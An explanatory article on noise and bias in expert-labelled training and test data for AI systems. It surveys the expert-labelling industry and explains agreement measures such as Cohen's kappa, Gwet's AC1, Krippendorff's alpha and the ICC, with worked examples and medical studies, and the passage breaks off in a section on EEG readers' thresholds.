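# Variance and bias in expert-labelled training data for AI systems

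## What are expert labels, and what kinds of error do they carry?

Many AI systems learn from answers that doctors, lawyers, engineers and other specialists supply, and developers test the finished systems against answers from the same kinds of people. For example, a radiologist marks a scan as showing a tumour, or a lawyer picks the better of two draft clauses. Such a judgement becomes an expert label when a developer records it as the answer a model should learn or should give in a test. An annotator is anyone who supplies labels, and an expert is an annotator with specialist training. The reference standard, which much of the literature calls "ground truth", is the set of answers that a developer treats as correct.

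An expert label is usually a record of what particular people thought on a particular day, rather than an established fact about the world. Qualified people give different answers to the same case, and one person may answer it differently a few months later. Statisticians call this scatter variance. A whole panel can also err in the same direction, which is called bias. Combining labels from several experts tends to reduce variance, but it doesn't remove a bias they all share.

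### What developers do with the labels

In supervised learning, a developer gathers cases, attaches an answer to each, and runs an algorithm that looks for a rule leading from the case to the answer. The rule is then applied to unlabelled cases. *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making* (Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from intensive care. Eleven consultants at a Glasgow hospital each graded the same 60 patient records from A (relatively stable) to E (severe cardiovascular instability). Each record held six values that the consultants regularly use: the doses of two drugs, the oxygen supplied, the oxygen level in the blood, blood pressure and heart rate. The researchers then trained a separate model on each consultant's grades. Training fits a model to the grades it is given, and no step checks those grades against anything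 else. Sylolypavan and colleagues note that classical supervised learning assumes all training labels are correct, so each model was trained as if its consultant's grades were correct, even though the consultants graded differently.

In that study, the labels served as training targets, answers for a model to reproduce. Language models write free text and often face questions with no single answer. Developers may then ask an expert which of two model answers is better, or ask for a rubric, a list of written criteria for scoring an answer. They turn these judgements into a reward, a number that the model is then trained to increase. Often a second model, the reward model, learns to predict the experts' scores and supplies the reward.

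Expert labels are also used to test models. *What Makes An Expert?* (Díaz and Smith, 2024) describes a project in which developers tested an algorithm against experts' readings of breathing waveforms from patients on ventilators. A mistake in a test label changes the model's score by marking a correct answer wrong, but it doesn't change what the model learns, as a mistake in a training label would.

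### Who counts as an expert

Machine-learning research uses the word "expert" broadly. Díaz and Smith reviewed 112 publications that described building a machine-learning system and had a term such as "domain expert" or "human expert" in the title. They found no explicit criteria for who qualified in 51 of them, and in 29 they could not infer a definition from the study's design either. Where they could identify a basis, it was usually a job (31 papers), a degree or certificate (30) or time spent working in the field (20), and some papers relied on more than one.

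Qualifications vary widely within those categories. One paper specified board-certified dermatologists, and another used engineers with more than ten years of experience in machine maintenance. The "experts in biology" who took part in a third paper's evaluation were three graduate students and an undergraduate.

Díaz and Smith's review is limited because they searched only titles and included only publications in English, and they describe the result as a snapshot. But the papers they reviewed had expertise in their titles, and papers that mention experts only in passing are unlikely to define them more carefully.

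Specialist training does not guarantee accurate labels. Díaz and Smith describe a 2019 study in which Patton and colleagues compared how social-work graduate students and community members judged which Twitter posts might predict violence offline. The community members noticed details about gang interactions that the students missed, although the students had formal training and community members had coached them for the task. An expert's accuracy on a given kind of case therefore has to be measured rather than inferred from their credentials.

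### The trade in expert data

Much of this labelling is now a business. By November 2025, companies such as Mercor, Surge AI, Scale AI and Turing were recruiting bankers, lawyers, engineers and doctors to help AI laboratories improve their models, in some cases for hundreds of dollars an hour, according to Bloomberg's *The New White-Collar Gig Economy* (2025). Mercor raised $750 million in November 2026 at a valuation of $20 billion (Riley, 2026, *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation to take AI agent evaluation*). Its revenue for the first half of 2026 was $614 million, about 91 per cent of it from companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose systems, according to financial documents obtained by the news site The Information and reported in Chinese by 茄子 (2026) in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*. Nvidia, which uses Mercor's labelling to develop its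 open models, has discussed investing in the company, according to The Information's *Nvidia Discusses Funding Its AI Data Supplier Mercor*.

The contractors evaluate how well an AI system handles small tasks, such as writing a financial memo or drafting a legal brief. Fortune (2026) found that advertised rates in January ranged from $10 an hour for bilingual experts to $150 for finance experts, and Mercor said its company-wide average was $86. According to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), by August the firm was paying 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day. That is roughly $133 each, so if the average rate was still $86 an hour, contractors worked about an hour and a half a day on average.

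Short stints seem to be normal across the industry. Fast Company Middle East reported that clients of another supplier, Invisible, may expect it to find 50 experts in computational biology overnight and deliver usable data within a week. Fitzpatrick, an industry executive, described most of the work as "hyper-specific experts for short sprints at a time". A panel assembled that quickly has little time to agree on a common standard, and the developer has little chance to learn how the experts differ.

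### Variance and bias

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, co-author of *Noise* (2021, with Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein), explained bias and noise to McKinsey using the example of several people estimating how long the same kitchen project will take. Their estimates differ, and on average they are too short. The average error is the bias, and the variability of the estimates is the noise. Bias in this sense does not imply prejudice, so even a panel of scrupulous doctors is biased if its grades are too high on average.

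To see how variance and bias combine, suppose the true score of a case is 60 and five experts score it independently.

| Expert | Score | Error (score minus 60) | Squared error | Distance from panel mean (68) | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 66 | 6 | 36 | −2 | 4 |
| B | 70 | 10 | 100 | 2 | 4 |
| C | 62 | 2 | 4 | −6 | 36 |
| D | 74 | 14 | 196 | 6 | 36 |
| E | 68 | 8 | 64 | 0 | 0 |
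| Mean | 68 | 8 | 80 | 0 | 16 |

The mean squared error, the usual measure of total error, is 80. The panel's average lies 8 points above the truth, and 8 squared is 64. The scores scatter around their own average with a variance of 16. The two parts add up exactly:

mean squared error = bias² + variance, or 80 = 64 + 16.

Squared bias and variance always add up to the mean squared error, because the labels' distances from the panel mean sum to zero, so the cross-terms cancel. Kahneman gives the same equation in Behavioral Scientist's *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, with "noise squared" in place of variance, because noise there is the standard deviation, the square root of the variance.

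If the developer replaces the five scores with their average, 68, the variance of 16 disappears but the squared bias of 64 remains. A larger panel would not help much. If the experts are drawn independently from a larger pool, the average of *n* experts' scores has an expected squared error equal to the pool's squared bias plus its variance divided by *n*, so adding experts reduces only the second term.

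The table also shows that agreement among experts can be a poor guide to accuracy. Expert C, at 62, is closest to the truth but tied with D for farthest from the panel. A manager who ranked these five by how well they matched their colleagues would put C joint last and E first, although E is wrong by 8 points.

With yes-or-no labels, a majority vote often replaces the average, and an error the experts share can then do more harm. If five experts judge independently and each has a 70 per cent chance of being right, the majority is right about 84 per cent of the time. If a misleading feature of the case cuts each expert's chance to 30 per cent, the majority is right only about 16 per cent of the time, which is worse than a single expert.

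Kahneman told Behavioral Scientist that he suspected noise was a considerably worse source of error than bias in many situations. That may well be true of labels when a developer buys one opinion per case, since each label then contains all of one expert's noise. It is less likely to hold when several experts label every case and the developer averages their labels, because averaging reduces only the noise. The equation also needs a true value to measure error from. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein therefore exclude evaluative judgements from it, and a preference between two well-written answers may be such a judgement.

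### An experiment with underwriters

The best-known result in *Noise* comes from insurance. In 2015, according to Insurance Thought Leadership, Kahneman presented a series of cases to 48 underwriters, the specialists who set premiums, at a large insurance company. In remarks that the blog Conversable Economist (2019) reproduced, he said the cases were realistic and routine for the underwriters, and involved financial firms that wanted cover against fraud. Each underwriter read a case and put a dollar value on it.

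The researchers measured disagreement between pairs of underwriters by dividing the difference between their premiums by the average of the two. Premiums of $14,500 and $25,500, for example, differ by 55 per cent on this measure. The median difference in the audit was also 55 per cent, according to strategy+business' *How noisy is your company*. For claims adjusters, who decide how much to pay out, the median was 43 per cent. In a survey, 828 senior executives in various industries were asked how much variation they would expect among expert judgements, and their median answer was 10 per cent.

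Obtaining these figures did not require knowing the right premium, so they measure noise but cannot show bias, which here would mean the company charging too much or too little overall. They also come from a single firm, so the 55 per cent figure should not be applied to radiology or contract law. The executives' guess is more likely to apply elsewhere. People who run organisations full of experts expected only a fraction of the disagreement that the audit found.

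This kind of variation is a fault only in a system that should give one answer. Kahneman, quoted in The Conversation, defines noise as "the variability where you don't want it". Two underwriters at one company should charge the same client the same premium, but it is less obvious that two experts labelling a hard case should always agree.

### Level, pattern and occasion noise

Expert D gave the case a 74, six points above the panel. There are several possible reasons, and one score cannot separate them.

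D may be a severe marker who scores every case about six points higher than colleagues do. Steady differences in strictness between annotators are called level noise. D may instead agree with the others on most cases but react strongly to something in this one, such as an abnormal heart rate that the others consider minor. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein use the term "pattern noise" for these differences in how annotators respond to particular cases. They can occur even between two annotators with identical average scores. D may also have been tired, or have just scored a much milder case, and would give this case a 67 next week. Occasion noise is this variation in one person's judgments of the same case at different times.

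A single score is then a sum:

score = true value + shared bias + level difference + pattern difference + occasion difference.

If level noise, pattern noise and occasion noise are unrelated to one another, their variances add up to the total variance between labels. To separate them, a developer needs the same experts to score many of the same cases, and to score some of those cases twice. If each case has only one label, from whichever expert was free, no later analysis can separate the three. *Noise: A Flaw in Human Judgment* tentatively suggests that pattern noise is typically the largest of the three and occasion noise is often a small share, though it expects exceptions.

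The term "bias" can be confusing because it applies to both individual experts and panels. An expert's personal bias is their steady lean. If the gaps in the table recur on every case, D has a personal bias of 14 points and C has one of 2. The panel as a whole leans 8 points too high, which is its shared bias. The remaining differences, 6 points up for D and 6 points down for C, are level noise. A severe marker therefore adds to the variance when colleagues are milder, and to the shared bias when they are just as severe. If all five experts had given a 74, the variance would be zero, but every label would have a squared error of 196.

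### Where the inconsistency starts

These terms sort errors by their shape. The causes are a different matter, and Sylolypavan and colleagues collect the main ones from earlier research.

Some causes of labelling error lie outside the expert. The record may lack information, because the image is poor or the test that would decide the question is missing, and each annotator fills the gap with their own assumption. The instructions may also be unclear. If a guideline uses the word "severe" without giving a threshold, each annotator chooses one and probably keeps to it, which produces level noise, a consistent difference between annotators in how severely they rate cases. In medicine, the profession may not have settled the definition. Sylolypavan and colleagues point to continuing disagreement over what counts as sepsis, a leading cause of death in intensive care.

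Other causes lie with the annotator. An annotator may lack expertise in some kinds of case, as a general radiologist might with rare tumours, and their errors are then concentrated in those cases. Momentary slips, such as misreading a number, pressing the wrong key or losing concentration at the end of a long list, mostly add occasion noise. Differences in judgement remain even when the information is adequate, the instructions are clear, and the experts are competent and make no slips. For example, two good doctors may weigh a falling blood pressure against a steady heart rate and reach different conclusions.

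Any of these except the isolated slip can also produce shared bias. If the missing test would have shifted every reader's label in the same direction, or if every panel member learned the same outdated rule, the labels will agree but be wrong.

Sylolypavan and colleagues inferred by elimination that the differences between the Glasgow consultants came mainly from the consultants' own biases, judgement and noise. The consultants were highly experienced, the task was well understood and there were only 60 records to grade.

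## How is agreement between experts measured?

Percentage agreement is the share of cases on which two experts give the same label. It is the easiest measure to compute, but it often misleads. Suppose two radiologists each mark 5 per cent of scans as showing a tumour, at random, without looking at any. Both answer "no" on 90.25 per cent of scans and "yes" on 0.25 per cent, so they agree 90.5 per cent of the time even though their labels contain no information about tumours.

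Percentage agreement also doesn't measure how far apart two answers are. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), clinicians rated how safely chatbots responded to users at risk of suicide. The most common disagreement, between "best practice" and "high potential for harm", made up 27.5 per cent of the 229 disagreements. Percentage agreement treats these the same as disagreements between neighbouring ratings. Some researchers therefore count near misses as agreement, which can overstate how closely the experts agree. In *MedSkillAudit* (2026), two experts ranked 75 skills, which are add-on capabilities for AI agents that do medical research. They chose the same rank for 37 per cent of the skills and came within one rank of each other for 75 per cent. Neither figure corrects for agreement by chance.

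### Cohen's kappa and rare findings

Chance-corrected agreement makes that allowance. The best-known version for two annotators is Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen published in 1960:

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the proportion of cases on which the experts agree. Pe is the proportion on which they would agree if each expert kept the same overall rate of "yes" answers but assigned them to cases at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at the level of chance, and negative for agreement below chance.

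The table shows two experts, A and B, answering yes or no on 100 cases of a rare finding and 100 cases of a common one.

| | Rare finding | Common finding |
|---|---|---|
| Both say yes | 10 | 40 |
| Only A says yes | 10 | 10 |
| Only B says yes | 5 | 5 |
| Both say no | 75 | 45 |
| Observed agreement, Po | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Chance agreement, Pe | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.48 | 0.70 |

For the rare finding, A says yes 20 times and B says yes 15 times. By chance, both would say yes in 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.03 of cases and both would say no in 0.80 × 0.85 = 0.68, so Pe is 0.71 and kappa is 0.14 / 0.29 = 0.48. For the common finding, A says yes 50 times and B says yes 45 times, so Pe is 0.225 + 0.275 = 0.50 and kappa is 0.35 / 0.50 = 0.70.

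The experts disagree on 15 cases in each column. Two people who mostly answer "no" will often agree by chance, which leaves less room for agreement beyond chance, so the same 15 disagreements lower kappa more. Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, call this combination of high agreement and low kappa a paradox.

Kappa can be low even when clinicians agree on most patients. In *A comparison of Cohen’s Kappa and Gwet’s AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability* (Wongpakaran et al., 2013), pairs of clinicians in Chiang Mai, Thailand, interviewed 67 patients for personality disorders. One pair, who saw 19 patients, agreed on 89 per cent of them for antisocial disorder and 84 per cent for schizoid disorder, but kappa was lower for antisocial disorder (0.44) than for schizoid disorder (0.57). The pair had jointly diagnosed one patient as antisocial and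 three as schizoid. Another pair agreed on nine of ten patients for dependent disorder but had a kappa of zero, because one of the two clinicians never gave that diagnosis.

Whether this is a fault in kappa depends on what the labels are for. For the rare finding, at least one expert in the table said yes to 25 cases, and both said yes to only 10 of those. For the common finding, at least one said yes to 55 cases, and both said yes to 40. A developer training a tumour detector needs reliable positives, so the labels for the rare finding really are worse for that purpose.

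The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed an alternative to kappa, AC1, that is less affected by how rare a finding is. It has the same form as kappa but sets chance agreement at 2q(1 − q), where q is the average of the two experts' "yes" rates. Gwet reasoned that experts agree by chance only when at least one of them is guessing, so chance agreement should be set lower than in kappa. For the rare finding, q is 0.175, chance agreement is 0.29 and AC1 is 0.79. For the common finding, AC1 is 0.70.

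In the Thai data, AC1 was 0.87 for antisocial disorder and 0.89 for dependent disorder, which had a kappa of zero. Wongpakaran and colleagues, with Gwet as a co-author, concluded that AC1 was superior. But the clinicians never agreed that a patient had dependent disorder, so the 0.89 reflects only agreement on its absence. If percentage agreement stays the same, AC1 rises and kappa falls as a finding becomes rarer. Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025) warn in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* that AC1 and kappa values cannot be compared. The four counts used to calculate the coefficients are more informative than either one, and they take up little space in a paper.

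The counts also show the direction of the disagreements, which barely affects kappa. If all 15 disagreements on the common finding had been cases where only A said yes, kappa would have been 0.71 instead of 0.70. The disagreements all went in one direction in *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026), a study of how chatbots answer a simulated user who is becoming psychotic. One coder judged 43 replies against two definitions of advising the user to disengage, and a second coder repeated the work. The kappas were 0.68 and 0.90, and the second coder was stricter in all nine disagreements.

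### Panels, gaps and ordered scales

Few labelling projects have just two experts who both label every case. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to panels of any size and allows different people to label different cases. But every case must have the same number of labels, and the measure ignores any order among the categories, so a disagreement between mild and severe counts the same as one between mild and moderate. For two annotators, a weighted kappa gives partial credit when their labels are close. The two experts in *MedSkillAudit* had a weighted kappa of only 0.27, although they were within one rank of each other on three-quarters of the skills.

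Krippendorff's alpha handles panels, gaps and ordered scales together. Its formula is

α = 1 − Do / De

where Do is the average disagreement between labels given to the same case. De is the average disagreement between labels drawn at random from the whole pool, whichever case and annotator they came from. The user chooses a distance to suit the scale. For unordered categories, two labels are 0 apart if they match and 1 apart if they differ. For numerical scores, the distance is the squared difference. *PsyAgent* (2026), for example, used the unordered version to summarise three raters' choices between two answers across 90 pairs.

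Alpha can be calculated when labels are missing, as long as some cases have two or more labels. This suits commercial projects, where few experts see every case. Alpha still has the prevalence problem, which affects all kappa-like measures according to *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects*. It also doesn't separate consistent differences between experts from random variation, as Geijer and colleagues point out.

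### Outlines drawn on images

Some labels are shapes that a specialist draws on an image, such as the edge of a tumour or each damaged patch on a photograph of the retina, and the model learns to reproduce them. Percentage agreement over pixels is almost useless for these labels. If two experts each mark 1,000 pixels in an image of a million and only 500 of those coincide, they still agree on 99.9 per cent of pixels, nearly all of them background.

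Overlap measures ignore the background that neither expert marked. The Dice coefficient is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two marked areas, here 1,000 / 2,000 = 0.50. Intersection over union (IoU) is the shared area divided by the total area that either expert marked, here 500 / 1,500 = 0.33. Both measures always rank pairs of outlines in the same order, since Dice = 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), but Dice is larger unless the overlap is perfect or absent. *Explainable Fundus Image Curation and Lesion Detection in Diabetic Retinopathy* (Mihai and Groza, 2025) instead computes Cohen's kappa with every pixel as a case. When background fills most of the image, kappa is close to Dice, 0.50 in the example.

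In *Retinal lesion annotation on fundus imaging*, Lepetit-Aimon, Playout and colleagues (2026) asked three senior retina specialists to mark four kinds of diabetic damage on 51 photographs. The average intersection over union (IoU) between two specialists was 0.16. When the researchers kept only the lesions that at least two specialists had detected, the average rose to 0.47. Much of the disagreement was therefore about whether a lesion was there, which a single overlap score doesn't show.

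Overlap also penalises small objects. If two experts draw the same square one pixel apart, the IoU is 0.95 when the square is 40 pixels wide but 0.60 when it is 4 pixels wide. In the retinal study, IoU on jointly detected lesions ranged from 0.40 for microaneurysms, which are tiny bulges in the blood vessels, to 0.58 for the much larger cotton-wool spots. Earlier studies that Lepetit-Aimon and colleagues cite found Dice values of 0.83 to 0.98 for the optic disc, but these are weak evidence of how well specialists outline lesions because the disc is a large structure that every eye has.

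Agreement on outlines can also differ from agreement on the diagnosis. When the same three specialists graded the disease just by looking at the photographs, they reached 0.92 on AC2, the version of AC1 for ordered scales. That figure probably overstates their agreement, since 37 of the 51 images had the same reference grade, but it is still well above their agreement on outlines.

### Scores and the intraclass correlation

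For numerical scores, the usual measure is the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variance in ratings that reflects real differences between the cases. Shrout and Fleiss described six forms of it in *Intraclass correlations* (1979), and later statisticians extended the list to ten. *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research* (Koo and Li, 2016) urges researchers to state which form they used, because each rests on different assumptions.

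Studies of expert labels often report ICC(2,1) and ICC(2,k). Both assume that every expert rates every case and that the experts are a random sample from a larger pool. *Robust Permutation Test of Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Assessing Agreement* writes each rating as the overall mean plus a case effect, a rater effect and a residual. If V stands for variance, then

ICC(2,1) = V(cases) / [V(cases) + V(raters) + V(residual)]

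ICC(2,k) = V(cases) / [V(cases) + (V(raters) + V(residual)) / k]

ICC(2,1) measures the reliability of one expert's score, and ICC(2,k) measures the reliability of the average of k experts' scores. The variance between raters, V(raters), corresponds to level noise, and the residual variance contains pattern noise and occasion noise.

The Spearman–Brown formula converts one into the other. If r is the reliability of a single expert, the reliability of the mean of k experts is

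k × r / [1 + (k − 1) × r]

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists score 360 chatbot answers to mental-health prompts on eight 5-point scales. The pooled ICC(2,1), which measures the reliability of a single rater's scores, was 0.269. For the mean of three raters, the Spearman-Brown formula gives (3 × 0.269) / (1 + 2 × 0.269) = 0.525, which matches the ICC(2,k) they report. To reach 0.75 at the same single-rater reliability, a developer would need nine psychiatrists per answer. The formula assumes that the extra experts come from the same pool and judge independently.

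A paper can thus report a much higher reliability even though the experts agreed no more closely. The appropriate measure depends on how the developer uses the labels. If three experts score every case and the model learns from the average, ICC(2,k) is appropriate, but if each case goes to one expert, the labels are only as reliable as ICC(2,1). When a paper omits the single-rater value, readers can calculate it by inverting the formula. *PsyEvo* (2026), a study of an AI counselling agent, reports a reliability of 0.58 for the mean of three raters' overall scores, which implies about 0.32 for one rater.

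The ICC also depends on which cases the experts see. If V(raters) and V(residual) add up to 1 and the cases have a variance of 4, ICC(2,1) is 0.80. If the same experts rate a more uniform set of cases with a variance of 0.5, and V(raters) and V(residual) stay the same, it falls to 0.33. A developer who sends experts only the difficult, similar-looking cases will probably get a lower ICC, even if the experts' judgement is no worse.

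### Why a negative value need not mean opposite rankings

ICC(2,1) and alpha are both lower when experts use different parts of a scale, even if they rank the cases in the same order.

| Case | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 2 |
| 2 | 7 | 3 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 |
| 4 | 9 | 5 |

The experts rank the cases identically, and the ordinary correlation between their scores is 1, but their scores are always 4 points apart. Do, the average squared difference between their scores on the same case, is therefore 16. De, the average squared difference across all pairs of the eight scores, is only 12 because many of those pairs come from the same expert and lie close together. Alpha is therefore 1 − 16/12 = −0.33. On the same scores, ICC(2,1) is 0.17. If B had scored every case only 1 point below A, alpha would have been 0.71.

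The lowest alpha in the psychiatrists' study was −0.203, on a scale for how well an answer made clear the limits of an AI system. Jafari and colleagues interpret this to mean that when one rater scored high, the others systematically scored low, but their figures point mainly to a difference in how high the psychiatrists scored overall. One gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 answers, or 92 per cent, while another averaged 3.8. When the more lenient psychiatrist gave a 4, the stricter one gave a 2 in 96 per cent of cases, only slightly more often than across all answers. ICC(2,1) on this scale was 0.087, which is very low but above zero.

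Alpha can also be negative when the ratings barely vary. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, four raters judged how far each chatbot had recognised the user's psychosis on each of 30 days. Four of the chatbots never recognised it, and their scores stayed at the bottom of the scale. Alpha for those four was negative, although the raters agreed on them more than on any others. Because the scores varied so little between days, a few stray ratings were enough to push Do above De.

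Whether it matters that one expert scores higher than another depends on the task. A developer who mixes labels from a strict and a lenient expert, without recording who gave which, adds error to the training data. A developer who wants to know which of two systems is better may be able to ignore the difference if each expert scores both. In *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists* (2026), raters' scores for consultations had an ICC(2,1) of 0.57, but correlations between pairs of raters were as high as 0.92, so the raters agreed more on the order of the consultations than on the exact scores. *PsyEvo* notes that low agreement alone does not show whether raters put the systems in the same order. Finding that out requires comparing the systems within each rater's own scores.

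### Testing experts against themselves

In a test–retest check, one expert labels the same cases twice, and the two rounds are treated as if they came from two annotators. Any of the coefficients above will then measure the expert's consistency. The rounds must be far enough apart for the expert to forget the original answers, and shuffling the cases helps. Lepetit-Aimon and colleagues, whose specialists had marked the same photographs before, thought a gap of two years was probably enough.

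Testing agreement by repeating an assessment suits records that do not change. *Intra and Inter-Rater Variability in the Interpretation of White Blood Cell Scintigraphy* applied this method to scans used to detect infection around artificial hips and knees. Three readers classified scans as positive or negative, and the researchers compared each reader's first and second readings using kappa and AC1. They calculated that they needed 59 scans to test agreement against a kappa of 0.50 with 90 per cent power, so a retest on a dozen cases would provide little evidence. Results are harder to interpret when the assessment is of a patient. Thai clinicians interviewed each patient twice, four to six weeks apart, with a different clinician doing the second interview, so a changed diagnosis might reflect the clinician, the day or a change in the patient.

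An expert's self-agreement can overstate how well their labels reflect real differences between cases, because a retest doesn't separate those differences from the expert's stable quirks. Suppose real differences between cases have a variance of 6, level noise 1, pattern noise 2 and occasion noise 1. ICC(2,1) across the panel is 6/10, or 0.60. One expert's retest reliability is higher, at (6 + 2) / (6 + 2 + 1), or 0.89, because the expert's level is the same in both rounds and their pattern of reactions repeats.

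### What counts as good agreement

Researchers usually describe a coefficient's value with a word. Wongpakaran and colleagues list three scales for kappa, from Landis and Koch, Altman, and Fleiss. Jafari and colleagues use Cicchetti's scale for the ICC and Krippendorff's threshold for alpha, while *Scoring reading parameters*, a study of reading tests, uses Koo and Li's scale for the ICC.

| Scale | Coefficient | Bands | Word for 0.45 |
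|---|---|---|---|
| Landis and Koch | Kappa | 0.20 or less slight; to 0.40 fair; to 0.60 moderate; to 0.80 substantial; above that almost perfect | Moderate |
| Altman | Kappa | 0.20 or less poor; to 0.40 fair; to 0.60 moderate; to 0.80 good; above that very good | Moderate |
| Fleiss | Kappa | Below 0.40 poor; to 0.75 intermediate to good; above that excellent | Intermediate to good |
| Cicchetti | ICC | Below 0.40 poor; to 0.59 fair; to 0.74 good; 0.75 or more excellent | Fair |
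| Koo and Li | ICC | Below 0.50 poor; to 0.75 moderate; to 0.90 good; above that excellent | Poor |
| Krippendorff | Alpha | Below 0.67 unreliable; to 0.80 acceptable for tentative conclusions; above that good | Unreliable |

An ICC of 0.45 is "fair" under Cicchetti's guidelines and "poor" under Koo and Li's. These boundaries are conventions. Landis and Koch acknowledged that their own were arbitrary, as *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes, but still recommended them as a guide.

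Papers also tend to use verbal labels that don't match the scales they cite. *MedSkillAudit* describes its ICC(2,1) of 0.30 as "poor-to-fair" under Koo and Li's framework, which has no "fair" band, and in the next sentence calls the human baseline moderate. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 0.08 to 0.49, all of which is "poor" by Koo and Li's bands. Wongpakaran and colleagues interpreted kappa and AC1 on the same scale, so agreement on the schizoid diagnoses was "moderate" or "substantial" depending on the coefficient. Geijer and colleagues consider Landis and Koch's labels inappropriate for AC1, and add that no coefficient connects directly to clinical usefulness and that the same value may be sufficient in one setting but not in another. This also applies to training data. A single-rater reliability of 0.50 may be tolerable if the developer averages many labels per case, but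 unacceptable in a test set with one label per case.

### Agreement on the wrong answer

Every coefficient in this section compares experts only with one another, so none measures whether they are right. Suppose that 10 of the 75 cases in which A and B both said no to the rare finding were tumours that both of them missed. Percentage agreement is still 85 per cent and kappa is still 0.48, because both measures count those 10 cases as agreements. With numerical scores, every expert on a panel could add 10 points to every case without changing the ICC or alpha. Similarly, the reliability that the Spearman–Brown formula gives for a panel's average approaches 1 as the panel grows, even if that average is badly wrong.

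Researchers in the retinal study interviewed the specialists afterwards and learned that several of the microaneurysms two of them had marked were dust on the camera lens. The specks appeared at the same coordinates in images of different patients' eyes. If two specialists mark the same speck, their overlap score rises even though both are wrong.

Experts can also agree because they started from the same annotations. In a later phase of that study, one of the senior specialists and two junior ones corrected outlines that an AI model had drawn on 16 of the photographs. The average IoU rose to 0.71. But 90 per cent of the lesions in the final maps came from the model, and the annotators changed the boundaries of only four of those they kept. The 0.71 therefore measures how rarely the three annotators altered the model's outlines, and any lesion that the model drew wrongly and nobody corrected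 counts as agreement.

Shared error is especially dangerous when a developer uses agreement to decide whose labels to keep. Mihai and Groza propose discarding a clinician's annotations of an image if they agree poorly with too many of the others. This removes careless annotations, but it also removes correct ones when the other clinicians share an error.

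## How far do experts disagree, and where does the disagreement come from?

Agreement among experts ranges from almost perfect to no better than chance, sometimes within one specialty. Most of the good measurements come from medicine. *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens* (Elmore, Longton and colleagues, 2015) compared 115 pathologists' diagnoses with those of a panel of three specialists. In *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (2013), two clinicians separately interviewed each psychiatric patient and made a diagnosis using a new edition of the diagnostic manual. In *Interrater Reliability of Expert Electroencephalographers Identifying Seizures and Rhythmic and Periodic Patterns* (Jing, Ge and colleagues, 2023), 30 specialists sorted ten-second segments of EEG (recordings of the brain's electrical activity) into six categories.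 In *Extraction of clinical data on major pulmonary diseases from unstructured radiologic reports*, lung specialists read written reports of chest X-rays and recorded the diseases they described. The table adds the retinal study and the insurance audit from earlier sections.

| Task | Measure | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast biopsies, all | Match with the panel's diagnosis | 75.3% | Elmore and colleagues |
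| Breast biopsies, atypia only | Match with the panel's diagnosis | 48% | Elmore and colleagues |
| Major depression | Kappa | 0.28 | *DSM-5 Field Trials, Part II* |
| Post-traumatic stress disorder | Kappa | 0.67 | *DSM-5 Field Trials, Part II* |
| EEG segments | Agreement between pairs; kappa | 52%; 0.42 | Jing and colleagues, 2023 |
| Lung diseases in X-ray reports | Fleiss' kappa, by disease and hospital | 0.38 to 0.94 | *Extraction of clinical data* |
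| Retinal lesions | Lesions that at least two of three specialists marked | 62% | Lepetit-Aimon and colleagues |
| Insurance premiums | Median difference between two underwriters | 55% | Insurer's audit, 2015 |
| Insurance claims | Median difference between two adjusters | 43% | Insurer's audit, 2015 |

The rows measure different things, so they don't form a ranking. In the two insurance rows, a higher figure means less agreement. There is much less evidence from outside medicine, and the table has nothing comparable for law or software engineering.

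The biopsy figures measure how often pathologists agreed with a panel, not how often they agreed with each other. Working alone, the panel's three members all gave the same diagnosis for 180 of the 240 biopsies, and they settled the rest by discussion. Atypia, in which cells look abnormal but are not cancerous, was the hardest category. A panel member's first diagnosis matched the panel's final one in 80 per cent of atypia readings, compared with 97 per cent for invasive cancer. The 115 pathologists gave a milder diagnosis than the panel in 35 per cent of atypia readings and a more serious one in 17 per cent. Since the panel's diagnosis is the only standard for comparison, it could be that the pathologists lean towards milder diagnoses or that the panel leans towards more serious ones.

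The overall figure of 75.3 per cent also depends on the mix of cases. Elmore and colleagues deliberately included more atypia than pathologists normally see, which lowered the figure. They gave participants one slide per case and no standard definitions, so a pathologist with more slides and a colleague to consult might do better.

Agreement on a psychiatric diagnosis can vary widely between hospitals. Kappa for major depression was 0.42 at one site and 0.13 at another. For bipolar I disorder it was 0.73 at the Mayo Clinic and 0.27 in San Antonio. Some of the disagreement may reflect changes in the patients, because the two interviews were four hours to two weeks apart, according to *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part III*.

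Sylolypavan and colleagues quote a kappa of 0.085 for pneumonia in X-ray reports, from an earlier study by Xia and Yetisgen-Yildiz. This is far below the lowest value for reports in the table. It is also below the 0.44 that *Pediatric chest radiograph interpretation in a real-life setting* found between radiologists and emergency paediatricians who read the X-rays themselves to rule out bacterial pneumonia. A figure this low should not be taken as typical of the task.

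### Thresholds, findings and tools

In the EEG studies, much of the disagreement comes from how readily each expert marks a finding as present. Jing and colleagues plotted each specialist's rate of correct detections against their rate of false alarms, taking the group's consensus as correct. The points lay close to a single curve, which accounted for about 95 per cent of the variation. Specialists who found more seizures also raised more false alarms, as one would expect if they saw much the same thing in the recordings but used different thresholds for calling it a seizure.

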